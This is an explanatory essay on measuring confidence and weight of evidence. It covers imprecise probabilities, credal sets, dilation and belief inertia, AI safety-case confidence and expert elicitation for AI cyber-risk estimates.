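Ann can easily count draws, but she may find it much harder to say how many draws a report from twenty network defenders is equivalent to. Keynes doubted that such comparisons are always possible. Hill leaves the question open, but mentions one account on which they are. It starts from a uniform prior, so that every number of red balls is equally likely before the draws, and equates the weight behind a judgement with the judgement's probability after the draws. The probability that at least 8 of the 20 balls are red is then 0.68 after two draws, 0.81 after ten and 0.996 after a hundred. Adopting this account would turn confidence back into a second-order probability, but Mastrandrea and colleagues told their authors that confidence is not one.

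### Separating experts' beliefs from policymakers' caution

Hill argues that his model also separates a person's beliefs from their caution, which a single credal set mixes together. Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a billion-dollar bet that a ball drawn from an urn will be black. They know only that the balls in the urn are black or white. Both judge bets by their lowest expected value. Ann chooses as if the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and Bob as if it lay between 0.25 and 0.75. Bob may believe something about the urn that Ann doesn't, or he may be less cautious. A model with one set for each of them cannot distinguish these explanations.

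Hill's model represents a person's beliefs by a nested family of sets, and their caution by a separate rule that picks a set from the family according to the stakes. Ann and Bob have different beliefs if her family lacks the set from 0.25 to 0.75, but they differ only in caution if their families are the same. Hill concludes that experts should supply the family and policymakers should decide how much confidence a decision requires. For the record of 3 successes in 10, the evaluator would give the developer the whole column of ranges, and the developer would decide which row to rely on.

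This is an advantage over the capacities in the third view, which mix belief with caution, but only if the expert reports several confidence levels. An expert who writes only "likely, with medium confidence" has already chosen how much precision to trade for confidence, and Hill wants to leave that choice to policymakers.

### Harris's criticism

Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Hill proposed in 2017 and 2018 that the IPCC adopt nested sets. Harris describes their example in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*. It concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A team begins with many probability distributions for climate sensitivity and sorts them into tiers of plausibility. The top tier contains two distributions and represents medium confidence. Adding the three distributions in the second tier raises this to high confidence. One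 of the top two distributions gives almost no probability to warming above 6°C, and the other gives just under 0.1. The team would therefore call such warming "very unlikely (medium confidence)", then consult all five distributions to give an answer with high confidence.

Harris asks what these distributions represent. Climate scientists' distributions mostly express a lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity, and there is no random process whose chances the scientists could be estimating. If the distributions were guesses at an objective chance, confidence could coherently be understood as the authors' credence that the set contains the right one.

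The distributions could instead be credences that are reasonable on all the available evidence. Harris finds this reading more plausible, but she points out that hardly anyone has worked out such credences, even for climate sensitivity, which researchers have studied for longer than most quantities. She also knows of no principled way to rank distributions that all fit the same evidence. The ranking cannot reflect Keynes's weight, contrary to what Helgeson and his colleagues suggest, because every set of distributions has the same weight if each distribution rests on all the evidence.

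The team could also begin with the distributions in published studies. Each study typically uses only part of the evidence, such as the climate of the distant past or the temperature record of the past century. A reviewer suggested to Harris treating these studies as imperfect experts and ranking them by reliability. She replied that a distribution based on one line of evidence does not represent anyone's opinion on all the evidence, so the highest and lowest values from several such distributions do not meaningfully bound a probability. In its 2021 report, the IPCC combined the lines of evidence before giving a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper end.

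Harris also objects that confidence in Hill's original model cannot be weight, because someone can become more confident just by making her judgement vaguer, with no change in her evidence. Hill has a good answer, which is that weight shows up when we hold the judgement fixed and change the evidence. In the table, confidence in the judgement "between 0.28 and 0.39" rises from low to high when the record grows from 10 attempts to 100. The table also gives one way to rank credences that fit the same evidence, by how many imaginary attempts each starting opinion is worth. But this ranking is only as well justified as the idea that weakly held starting opinions are more plausible, and it works only for counts. Nobody has a comparable ranking for estimates that draw on expert opinion and imperfect precedents, so Harris's objection still holds for most claims about dangerous capabilities.

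She does not propose an alternative, but notes that in a 2017 paper, Katharine Mach and colleagues proposed dropping the IPCC's confidence scale.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for some purpose. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ask how sure a developer can be of a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer must first check the argument's logic and deal with objections, and only then assign a probability, which the method's users call confidence. Treating confidence as a probability departs from the IPCC's rule.

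Barrett and colleagues explain the number with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been wrong once in every 20 such forecasts. She can say she is 95 per cent confident in her forecast, but the 95 per cent describes her forecasting process, not tomorrow's weather. Unlike the forecaster, developers of advanced AI have no long record of safety cases that turned out right or wrong.

Without that record, the number has to come from the parts of the argument. One part of their example is the claim that, within seven days, the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline. It depends on three steps, to which they assign invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The assumptions linking the evidence to each step get 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and the assumption that the steps follow each other without delay gets 0.8. Assurance 2.0 has two ways to combine the seven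 numbers:

- The product method multiplies them, which gives 0.17.
- The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each number from 1, adds up the results and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts here add up to 1.5, so the answer is −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0.

To reach 0.95 overall by either method, each of the seven numbers would have to be about 0.993. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify numbers that high for technology this new. A full safety case has many more parts, and with 70 independent parts at 0.993 each, the product would be only about 0.6.

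The product method assumes that the parts are independent, but the same staff and budget may be responsible for all three steps. Without that assumption, the seven numbers are compatible with any overall probability from 0 to 0.6. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim that is in any doubt lowers the total. A developer can correct for this by hand, but the correction is subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using the results to compare versions of an argument, and they attach little significance to the absolute values. Engineers seem to agree, since in a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only one of 19 practitioners viewed putting numbers on confidence in safety cases positively, and 13 viewed it negatively.

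Even a perfect method of combination would leave out the distinction that the fourth view is meant to capture. A probability of 0.6 that monitoring will detect an attack within a day could rest on two drills or on two hundred, and the product would be the same. Assurance 2.0 does have a separate step for "weighing the evidence", but the term differs from Keynes's. One of its measures even bears his name:

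Keynes(*C*, *E*) = log( P(*C* given *E*) / P(*C*) )

This measures how far the evidence raises the probability of a claim, so it is a measure of the balance of evidence. Popper's 3,000 coin tosses, split evenly between heads and tails, would therefore score zero for a claim about the next toss.

Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives a display with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and numerical confidence. The first three closely resemble what the IPCC asks its authors to judge. Barrett and colleagues rate numerical confidence as low in their sample display, and they expect it would be low in a realistic case too.

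Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, define confidence in a decision as a number from 0 to 1 that is "not a probability about the world". They compare it to the legal standard of "guilty beyond reasonable doubt", which they read as a claim that the evidence has reached a certain threshold. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both measure its accuracy at 94 per cent. The first hospital introduced the model through a randomised trial, records every case in which a doctor overrules it, and watches for changes in its performance. The second has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend with high confidence its decision to use the model.

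Srivastava and Sah do not specify how to calculate the number. They allow several methods, including a Bayesian posterior probability, which would give a developer the same kind of number as in Assurance 2.0. They also apply confidence to decisions, such as whether to release a model, whereas Hill applies it to judgements about probabilities. Low confidence in every estimate of the risk may give a developer high confidence that it should delay a release.

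AI evaluators already comment separately on how well supported their estimates are, as METR did when it warned about its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't use a formal scale. A scale would make such comments easier to compare, but existing scales come with conflicting rules for cases where evidence is thinnest. Suppose an evaluator has tested a model only on undefended networks, and her colleagues disagree about whether defenders would stop nine attacks in ten or none. Under the IPCC's rules, she should report that evidence is limited and agreement is low, and give neither a probability nor a confidence level. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an intelligence analyst in her position would be expected to give a probability and then say, in a separate sentence, that her confidence in it is low.

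## Does a wider range mean less evidence?

A range of probabilities would not need a separate confidence scale if its width showed how little evidence supported it. Walley tentatively suggested this use of width in 1991, and Peden measures the weight of evidence by subtracting the width from 1. The idea works in simple cases, such as the repeated trials in Walley's model. The philosopher Franz Huber interprets the width as the degree to which the evidence supports neither a claim nor its negation.

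Relevant evidence sometimes widens a range, and some ranges stay just as wide however much evidence comes in. So if relevant evidence always adds weight, as Keynes held, the width of a range can't measure lack of weight.

### Dilation

The philosopher Roger White published the best-known case in 2010, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through it. Let X be a claim you know nothing about, such as that a certain model has passed a secret test. A friend who knows whether X is true takes a coin you know is fair. She paints over both faces so you can't tell heads from tails, then writes whichever of "X" and "not-X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

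Before the toss, your credence in heads was 0.5. Now you know that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. A committee member who gave X a probability of *x* must therefore give heads a probability of *x*. If your range for X was 0 to 1, your range for heads has widened from exactly 0.5 to the full interval between 0 and 1. If "not-X" had come up, the same member would give heads a probability of 1 − *x*, and your range would again be 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation.

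White objected that the word on the upper face seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads, since you have no idea whether X is true. He also objected that you know in advance your range will be 0 to 1 whichever word comes up. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, your credences now should match the ones you expect to have later. So you should apparently have a range of 0 to 1 before the toss, even though you know the coin is fair.

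Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler focused on the first complaint. A range cannot dilate if every committee member treats the evidence as independent of the claim, and in White's case only a member with *x* = 0.5 does. A member who gives X a probability of 0.9 thinks "X" is probably on the heads side, so she treats seeing it as good evidence of heads. Someone with a single credence of 0.9 in X would also raise their credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.9 on seeing it. The word seems irrelevant only because you have no settled view about what it indicates.

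James Joyce replies to the second complaint by considering the committee's members individually. Each member satisfies the Reflection Principle, because she thinks the two words equally likely to come up, and *x* and 1 − *x* average 0.5. The two possible later states also differ, even though both give heads a range of 0 to 1, because the member who gives heads a probability of 0.9 after seeing "X" would have given it 0.1 after seeing "not-X". Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele agree that a person's beliefs consist of the whole set of functions, and that the range for one claim is only a summary.

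White's reasoning also seems to lead to impossible probabilities. If seeing "X" must leave the probability of heads at 0.5, then X must have a probability of 0.5 as well, because you now know that X and heads are true or false together. Suppose you know nothing about the colour of a marble, and your friend plays the game three times, with "the marble is red", "the marble is blue" and "the marble is green". You would have to give each colour a probability of 0.5, but the three probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

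These are good defences of credal sets, but they make width look worse as a measure of weight. After the toss, you have all your old evidence and one more relevant fact. By Keynes's rule, your evidence about heads now has more weight, yet the width has grown from 0 to 1. The range was narrow at the start because the coin was symmetrical, not because you had collected a lot of evidence.

Dilation also casts doubt on I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, which says roughly that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Suppose you can pay £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if the coin lands heads, and you judge bets by their lowest expected value. You would buy the ticket before the toss, when it is worth £50, but refuse it after seeing either word, so you would prefer not to look. Bradley and Steele argue that part of Good's result still holds for people whose probabilities are ranges.

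### Inertia

Suppose that one of two hypotheses must be true, and that new evidence is 99 times as probable under the first as under the second. By Bayes's theorem, a committee member who started with a credence of 0.5 in the first hypothesis moves to 0.99, while one who started at about 0.0001 reaches only about 0.01. If the members' starting credences cover everything between 0 and 1, their later ones will too, because whenever one member's credence changes, another member's moves to the old value. The committee's range therefore stays the same however strong the evidence is, which is called belief inertia.

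The same thing happens with a coin of unknown bias if the committee includes every possible starting opinion. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the range for the probability of heads on the next toss still runs from 0 to 1. Joyce accepts this result. He wrote that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance" because learning requires some prior view about how data should change your beliefs.

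He also mentioned a possible solution for people who do not share his views about evidence, which is to admit only members whose starting credence in heads lies between two limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9, and who do not completely rule out any interval of possible biases. Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that this fails. Consider a member who starts as if she had already seen 4,000 tosses, 3,500 of them heads. Her starting credence of 0.875 is within the limits. After 1,000 real tosses with 500 heads, it falls only to 0.8. For any finite record of tosses and any credence between 0.1 and 0.9, some member who met both conditions at the start will end up with that credence.

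Vallinder suggests instead that neither a member's imaginary heads nor her imaginary tails may outnumber the other by more than a fixed factor. But this again limits only the starting credence. If the factor is 9, the member with 3,500 heads and 500 tails still qualifies. Making the range shrink requires limiting the total number of imaginary tosses.

Walley's imprecise beta model avoids inertia by setting such a limit, the number *s*. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the model gives a range of 0.499 to 0.501 if *s* = 2, and 0.1 to 0.9 if *s* = 4,000.

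The model therefore assumes from the start that attempts resemble one another, even though its initial range for the probability that the first attempt succeeds, 0 to 1, looks like complete ignorance. With *s* = 2, every member gives a probability of at least two thirds that the first two attempts will have the same result. This assumption is why an evaluator who uses the model learns quickly. It is often sensible for repeated runs of one checkpoint on one network, but much less obviously so when the attempts involve different models or different networks. A narrow range does not show whether the assumption was justified.

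#### Vallinder's generalisation

Vallinder argues that inertia affects nearly every claim if we take the usual reason for using ranges seriously. On that reasoning, a person should admit every probability function that is compatible with her evidence, because excluding any of them would go beyond what she knows. The argument then asks which functions are compatible with no evidence at all:

1. A person who knows that a claim has a chance of 0.3 should give it a credence of 0.3. This restricts what she should believe *if* she learns the chance, but doesn't tell her which chances are likely.
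2. Her credence in the claim is the average of the possible chances, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Without evidence, nothing restricts those weights, so her range for any claim that could be true or false is 0 to 1.
3. She could narrow the range by learning the chance. But chances are not directly visible, and to infer one from, say, the shape of a coin, she must already believe that the time of day makes no difference. Her range for that belief is also 0 to 1.
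4. She could defer to an expert, but her range for the claim that this person is an expert is again 0 to 1.

The range for a claim therefore stays at 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically proves or disproves it. An evaluator who followed these rules could watch a model succeed in a thousand attempts and still have a range of 0 to 1 for the probability that the next attempt succeeds.

Hardly anyone would accept that, so one of the assumptions must be dropped. A person could discard committee members who gave too low a probability to what actually happened. But then the order in which she learns two facts can affect her conclusion, and she may discard every member. She could also start with a smaller committee, as people who use Walley's model do. Vallinder thinks this is reasonable, but it weakens the complaint that single credences go beyond the evidence, because people who use ranges then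 do so too, though to a lesser extent.

A defender of ranges can point out that a person with a single credence may also start with a stubborn opinion. Vallinder replies that enough data will eventually change a single stubborn opinion, however slowly, but a range that must include opinions of every degree of stubbornness never narrows, however much data comes in.

#### Peden's reply

In *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, Peden answers on behalf of evidentialists, who hold that beliefs should depend only on the evidence. He first considers a proposal from the philosopher Susanna Rinard to avoid ranges that run from 0 to 1. An evidentialist who started with 0.01 to 0.99 would have to explain why the evidence supports those endpoints and not 0.001 and 0.999. Peden adds that the evidentialist would also have to give a very low probability to a long run of heads, even with no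 evidence against one. With a top credence of 0.99 in each toss, the probability of 1,000 heads in a row is at most about 4 in 100,000. This second point holds only if the committee members treat the tosses as independent. A member who thinks the coin always lands the same way up could still give the run a probability of 0.99.

Peden prefers Kyburg's theory, in which a person recalculates the range from everything they know about frequencies instead of updating each probability function in a set. No functions that barely respond to evidence carry over, so a long record of tosses can narrow a range that began at 0 to 1. Peden also claims that the theory avoids inertia under surprisingly general conditions.

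The width still depends on how much risk of error the person accepts when she infers a frequency from a sample. Peden grants that evidentialists may let personal judgement affect how people weigh the hope of gaining true evidence against the fear of accepting false evidence, while insisting on strong objective limits. The accepted risk of error is easier to explain to a developer than the choice of *s*, but the test results don't determine it either.

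### Evidence that conflicts

Dilation and inertia both depend on a person starting out knowing nothing about something, but conflicting evidence is a more ordinary problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Walley's suggestion with the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one who reports that a coin is biased towards heads and one who reports that it is biased towards tails. A person has more evidence after hearing both reports than after hearing one, but her range may well be wider.

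Suppose one team reports that a model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts on a network. With *s* = 2, the range for the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 0.667 to 0.833. A second team tests the same model on the same network and reports 2 successes in 10. If the evaluator pools the results, the range becomes 0.455 to 0.545, and its width falls from 0.167 to 0.091. Ten successes in twenty attempts by a single team would give the same range, so the width does not reflect the teams' disagreement.

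If both teams were measuring the same success rate, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. The evaluator might reasonably suspect that the teams used different prompts or tools. If she doesn't know which set-up matches the case she cares about, she can report a range that covers both teams' ranges, from 0.167 to 0.833. Its width is 0.667, four times what it was before the second report, even though she now has twice as many attempts on record.

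Walley's model can be changed to react to conflict automatically by letting the committee members differ in how firmly they hold their opinions as well as in the opinions themselves. The table shows the range after 20 real attempts if the members all start with a credence between 0.7 and 0.8 and their opinions count as much as anywhere from 2 to 20 attempts.

| Result of 20 attempts | Range before | Range after | Change in width |
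|---|---|---|---|
| 15 successes, as expected | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.725 to 0.775 | 0.10 to 0.05 |
| 5 successes, contrary to expectation | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.291 to 0.525 | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The two results contain the same number of attempts, but one halves the width of the range and the other more than doubles it. The surprising result widens the range because members with firm opinions stay well above members with weak ones. This widening seems sensible, much like Yager's decision to treat conflict between experts as ignorance. The width is therefore a useful warning that something doesn't fit, but it doesn't measure how much evidence there is.

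### Joyce on specificity

In Joyce's account, the spread of a credal set reflects how specific the evidence is, meaning how narrowly it confines the probability. Learning that a coin's bias towards heads is somewhere between 2/3 and 1 is less specific than learning that it is exactly 2/3, even if the source is beyond doubt. Joyce never claimed that the spread measures the weight of the evidence. He looks for weight in how far the evidence has concentrated each credence function in the set on particular chances.

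When records are lost, the range can be wide even though there is a lot of evidence. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 attempts, and a fault destroys 400 of the logs. The surviving 600 record 300 successes and 300 failures. She has no idea whether successes or failures were more likely to be lost, so the true number of successes could be anywhere from 300 to 700.

| Evidence | Range for the next success (*s* = 2) | Width |
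|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts, 5 successes, complete logs | 0.417 to 0.583 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 attempts, 400 logs lost | 0.299 to 0.701 | 0.401 |
| 10,000 attempts, 4,000 logs lost | 0.300 to 0.700 | 0.400 |

The evaluator with 1,000 attempts has far more evidence than the one with ten, but her range is more than twice as wide. Running ten times as many attempts would hardly change it, because the committee members have different opinions about the lost logs. Each member would become almost certain of one success rate, but they would settle on different rates. Repairing the software that writes the logs would narrow the range much more than running the test again.

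A range can also be narrow with very little evidence behind it. Vallinder repeats an example of Joyce's in which an urn holds coins of unknown bias, and for every coin with one bias there is another with the opposite bias. If somebody picks a coin at random, the probability that its first toss lands heads is exactly 0.5, a range with a width of 0, although nobody has tossed the coin yet. If the first toss lands heads, that one relevant observation again widens the range. The probability of heads on the second toss can now be anything from 0.5, if all the coins are fair, to 1, if half have two heads and half have two tails.

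Joyce's account handles these cases better than the claim that width measures lack of weight. It also means that the range alone can't show how much evidence supports an estimate, as many people wanted it to. A reader who sees "0.3 to 0.7" can't tell whether the evaluator ran ten thousand attempts with bad logs or had a few attempts and a cautious committee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that credal sets can represent the difference between balance and weight in some cases but not all, and that it is unsettled what exactly represents weight.

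### Good evidence about older models

With AI models, the main doubt is often which evidence bears on the claim, which has been taken for granted so far. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial, with 153 participants, of whether AI help improves novices' laboratory work. Of the 77 participants with AI help, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6 per cent) without it.

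The trial is good evidence about the mid-2025 models it tested, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much in skill beforehand. However, there were only nine completions. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI help on the completion rate runs from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7, which barely includes a doubling of the rate.

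The trial is weaker evidence about a later model, which may give better instructions or make fewer mistakes. If an evaluator wants a probability range for the claim that the next novice with help from a later model will complete the tasks, Walley's model with *s* = 2 gives very different ranges depending on how she treats the 77 earlier results.

| Treatment of the results from mid-2025 models | Range for a later model | Width |
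|---|---|---|
| Fully relevant | 0.051 to 0.076 | 0.025 |
| Each worth a tenth of a new result | 0.041 to 0.247 | 0.206 |
| Irrelevant | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The middle row looks sensible, but the figure of one tenth does not come from the trial. Discounting also accounts only for knowing less about the newer model, when the evaluator may have reason to think it is better. She could instead admit a committee member who thinks that later models triple the completion rate, which would raise the upper probability in the first row to 0.23. She would need separate evidence for that opinion, perhaps from other tests that both models have taken.

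The resilience of a single credence also depends on how alike the evaluator judges the models to be. If she starts with a uniform prior and treats the old results as fully relevant, one more completion would raise her credence by about 0.01. If she counts each old result as a tenth of a new one, the increase would be about 0.08. Resilience therefore reflects the weaker evidence, but only after she has made that judgment, and the same is true of Joyce's formula for weight.

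Peden's measure can miss it altogether. If the evaluator treats the 77 participants as a sample of novices with help from any AI model, the exact 95 per cent interval for the frequency of completion is 0.014 to 0.128, and the weight is 0.89. Kyburg's third rule then gives a later model the same range and weight, as it did for the barely tested checkpoint. She can avoid this only by not treating the trial as a sample of that wider class.

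Under Keynes's rules, the trial adds weight to a claim about either model, if it is relevant to both. The rules don't establish that it adds more to one than to the other, because he compared weights only for the same conclusion. In a belief function, the evaluator could move part of her mass to ignorance, but she would have to choose how much. In a written statement of confidence, she could at least describe the problem directly, as "strong evidence about mid-2025 models, of uncertain relevance to this one". For a developer deciding whether to release a new model, that description is more useful than any width in the table, unless the width comes with the judgement of relevance that produced it.

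### The volume of a credal set

Machine-learning researchers face a version of this dispute when they want a program to report its epistemic uncertainty, meaning its lack of knowledge about a case. If the program produces a credal set over several possible answers, one natural measure is the size of the set. With two possible answers, the set is a line segment, and its length corresponds to the width of the range. With three, the size is an area, and with four, it is a volume.

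Yusuf Sale, Michele Caprio and Eyke Hüllermeier tested this idea in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* (2023). They concluded that volume is a meaningful measure when there are two outcomes, but less so when there are more.

Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, shows one reason why the volume of a credal set can be a poor measure of missing evidence. The probability of red is fixed, so the credal set is a line inside a triangle. A line has no area, so the set's volume is 0, the same as if the person knew the exact number of marbles of every colour.

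Volume also depends on how many categories the evaluator sorts the outcomes into. In Walley's model with *s* = 2, ten attempts leave a credal set that is one sixth as long in every direction as the set of all probability functions. It therefore fills one sixth of that set if there are two categories, one thirty-sixth if there are three, and about one part in 60 million if there are eleven. By this measure, adding categories almost eliminates the evaluator's ignorance, even though her evidence is still the same ten attempts.

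Later proposals compare upper and lower probabilities directly. In 2025, Siu Lun Chau, Caprio and Krikamol Muandet proposed a family of such measures, one of which is the largest width that the set gives to any claim. For Ellsberg's urn, this is 2/3, the width for blue. In Walley's model, it is 1/6 after ten attempts, regardless of the number of categories.

This version also makes White's coin less puzzling. The largest width was already 1 before the toss, because you knew nothing about X. The toss ties heads to X, so your ignorance about X now extends to heads, but the largest width stays at 1. It also doesn't fall, even though you have seen how the coin landed. And when the second team reports 2 successes in 10, the largest width rises from 0.167 to 0.667 for an evaluator who keeps both teams' ranges.

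## Asking experts and checking their answers

Walley's formula gives a range of probabilities when an evaluator has a count of successes. Nobody has counted how often criminals with a given AI model succeed in writing malware that works inside a large company. For probabilities like this one, experts have to provide both the estimate and an explanation of how much evidence supports it.

### Four questions and two rounds

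The risk-management organisation SaferAI asks its experts for both. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out four questions about each unknown quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that your range contains the true value?

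The "confidence" in the fourth question is how probable the expert thinks it is that the range contains the truth, not a rating of the evidence. Experts choose this number themselves because people asked for a range with a set confidence, such as 80 per cent, usually make it too narrow. The four questions reduce this overconfidence but don't eliminate it. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested them on epidemiologists and ecologists in three studies, and the experts' 80 per cent ranges contained the truth about 68 per cent of the time.

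An analyst must convert ranges with different confidence levels to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.3, her range is 0.2 to 0.5, and she is 60 per cent confident in it. A common method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 0.60. The expert did not give this range herself, and she might have chosen different limits if asked for 90 per cent. Murray and colleagues instead fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers, which also requires an assumption about the distribution's shape.

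The questions are part of the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator to catch misread questions and share evidence, but they do not have to agree. Afterward, they revise their own answers in private, and the analyst combines the results.

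Murray and colleagues considered using Walley's imprecise probabilities and belief functions for the last step, but noted that both can require a lot of computation. They chose a network of ordinary probabilities instead, so an expert's range for a success rate becomes a second-order probability, as in the first view.

### Weighting experts by their record

SaferAI gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which risk analysts have used since the 1980s, weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values create four bins, which over many questions should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers.

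If *s* is the share of answers that actually fell into each bin, *p* is the share that should have, and there are *N* questions, the analyst calculates

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and works out how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to get a result at least this large. That probability is the expert's calibration score. With ten questions, an expert whose bins hold 1, 4, 4 and 1 answers scores about 0.83. An overconfident expert with 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's distributions are, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Narrowness can separate two well-calibrated experts, but it cannot realistically rescue someone whose calibration is 400 times worse.

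Colson and Cooke (2017) tested weighting experts by their performance on test questions. In each of 33 studies, they used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a score that combines calibration and informativeness. They scored higher because they were more informative, although equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the held-back questions. The method needs test questions that resemble the real one. Questions about past ransomware attacks may show which experts exaggerate without showing which ones understand what next year's model will do.

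### What five minutes of discussion did

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-hour pilot of the IDEA protocol. Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a crime group would be to develop malware and deploy it successfully against a large company. Professional forecasters had estimated this probability at 25 per cent without AI. The experts gave estimates for five imaginary AI models, each defined by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team on each of the five tasks had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

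The estimates rose to 30–35 per cent for models available at the time, and to 40–65 per cent for a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. Much of the spread came from a split between the two discussion groups. For the second task, which took the fastest human team 42 minutes, their answers were:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (four experts) | 35 to 55% | 35 to 45% |
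| Group B (three experts) | 25.1 to 30% | 27 to 28% |

Group A thought that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Each group's discussion lasted five minutes and introduced no new test results, yet Group B's experts ended up within one percentage point of one another. Someone who saw only their final answers would see remarkable agreement and would not know that Group A's average was about 14 percentage points higher.

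The sample is tiny, and Murray and colleagues excluded two other experts who had misunderstood the question, but the cause of the split is still informative. The groups saw the same puzzles and disagreed about what solving them proves, so more puzzles of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, as Murray and colleagues conclude. Studies that measure how much a model helps real people attack a system would address it directly.

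### Disagreement between experts and imprecision within one

The pilot collected only best guesses, so their spread shows how far the experts disagreed but not how unsure each one was. A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), recorded both. Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts agreed to estimate ten factors in a model of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, at five levels of AI capability. A full set of answers was 50 best guesses, each with a range and written reasons, in each of two rounds.

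Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses lay further from the group's average. They found correlations from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, and suggest that some experts adjust their ranges sensibly while others may be consistently over- or underconfident. I would read less into these correlations, because an expert who knows something her colleagues don't should be far from the average and have a narrow range. The calculation also uses the raw width of each range, although one expert may have been 60 per cent confident in her range and another 95 per cent.

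To estimate the total risk, a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random and draws values from that expert's distributions. This keeps each expert's answers together, but the final distribution merges disagreement with imprecision:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their means

Suppose two experts both expect a success rate of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two others are certain, one that the rate is 0.1 and the other that it is 0.5. Each pair's combined distribution has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but the first pair needs more evidence, while the second needs to find out why each expert is so sure. Readers could distinguish the two cases if a report gave the average of the experts' variances separately from the variance of their means.

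Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The five characters' answers also varied less than the human experts' did, but this agreement is weak evidence because one model produced all five sets of answers.

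Human experts also made odd mistakes. One apparently ignored the baseline without AI and gave a figure only a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

Review by another expert can catch some errors. Murray and colleagues tested this by falsifying three estimates in a ransomware model, rewriting the reasons to match, and telling a reviewer only that some values might be false. In all three cases, the reviewer's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. In one case, they had raised the most likely success rate for running malicious code from 50 to 85 per cent, and the reviewer proposed 60. But the reviewer gave a range of 40 to 80 per cent for that step, while the original range was 20 to 90. The test could show that a best guess had been changed substantially, but not which of the two ranges had the right width.

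### Two groups that hardly moved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a much larger disagreement. In 2023 the Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The median sceptic initially gave a probability of about 0.001 that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median member of the concerned group gave about 0.25. Lohn turned these figures into triplets. After two months of reading and argument, the medians were 0.0012 and 0.20.

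A range from 0.001 to 0.25 would show how much the participants disagree, but it would describe the views of very few of them. Averaging doesn't help either, because the result, about 0.13, is far from both groups' medians.

The result also counts against using resilience as a sign of good evidence, because a stable estimate can come from a firm starting opinion as easily as from a long record of evidence. Both groups' estimates changed very little during two months of criticism. Yet the groups had access to much the same material, so at least one of them was far surer than that material justified. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected one of the best they found to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

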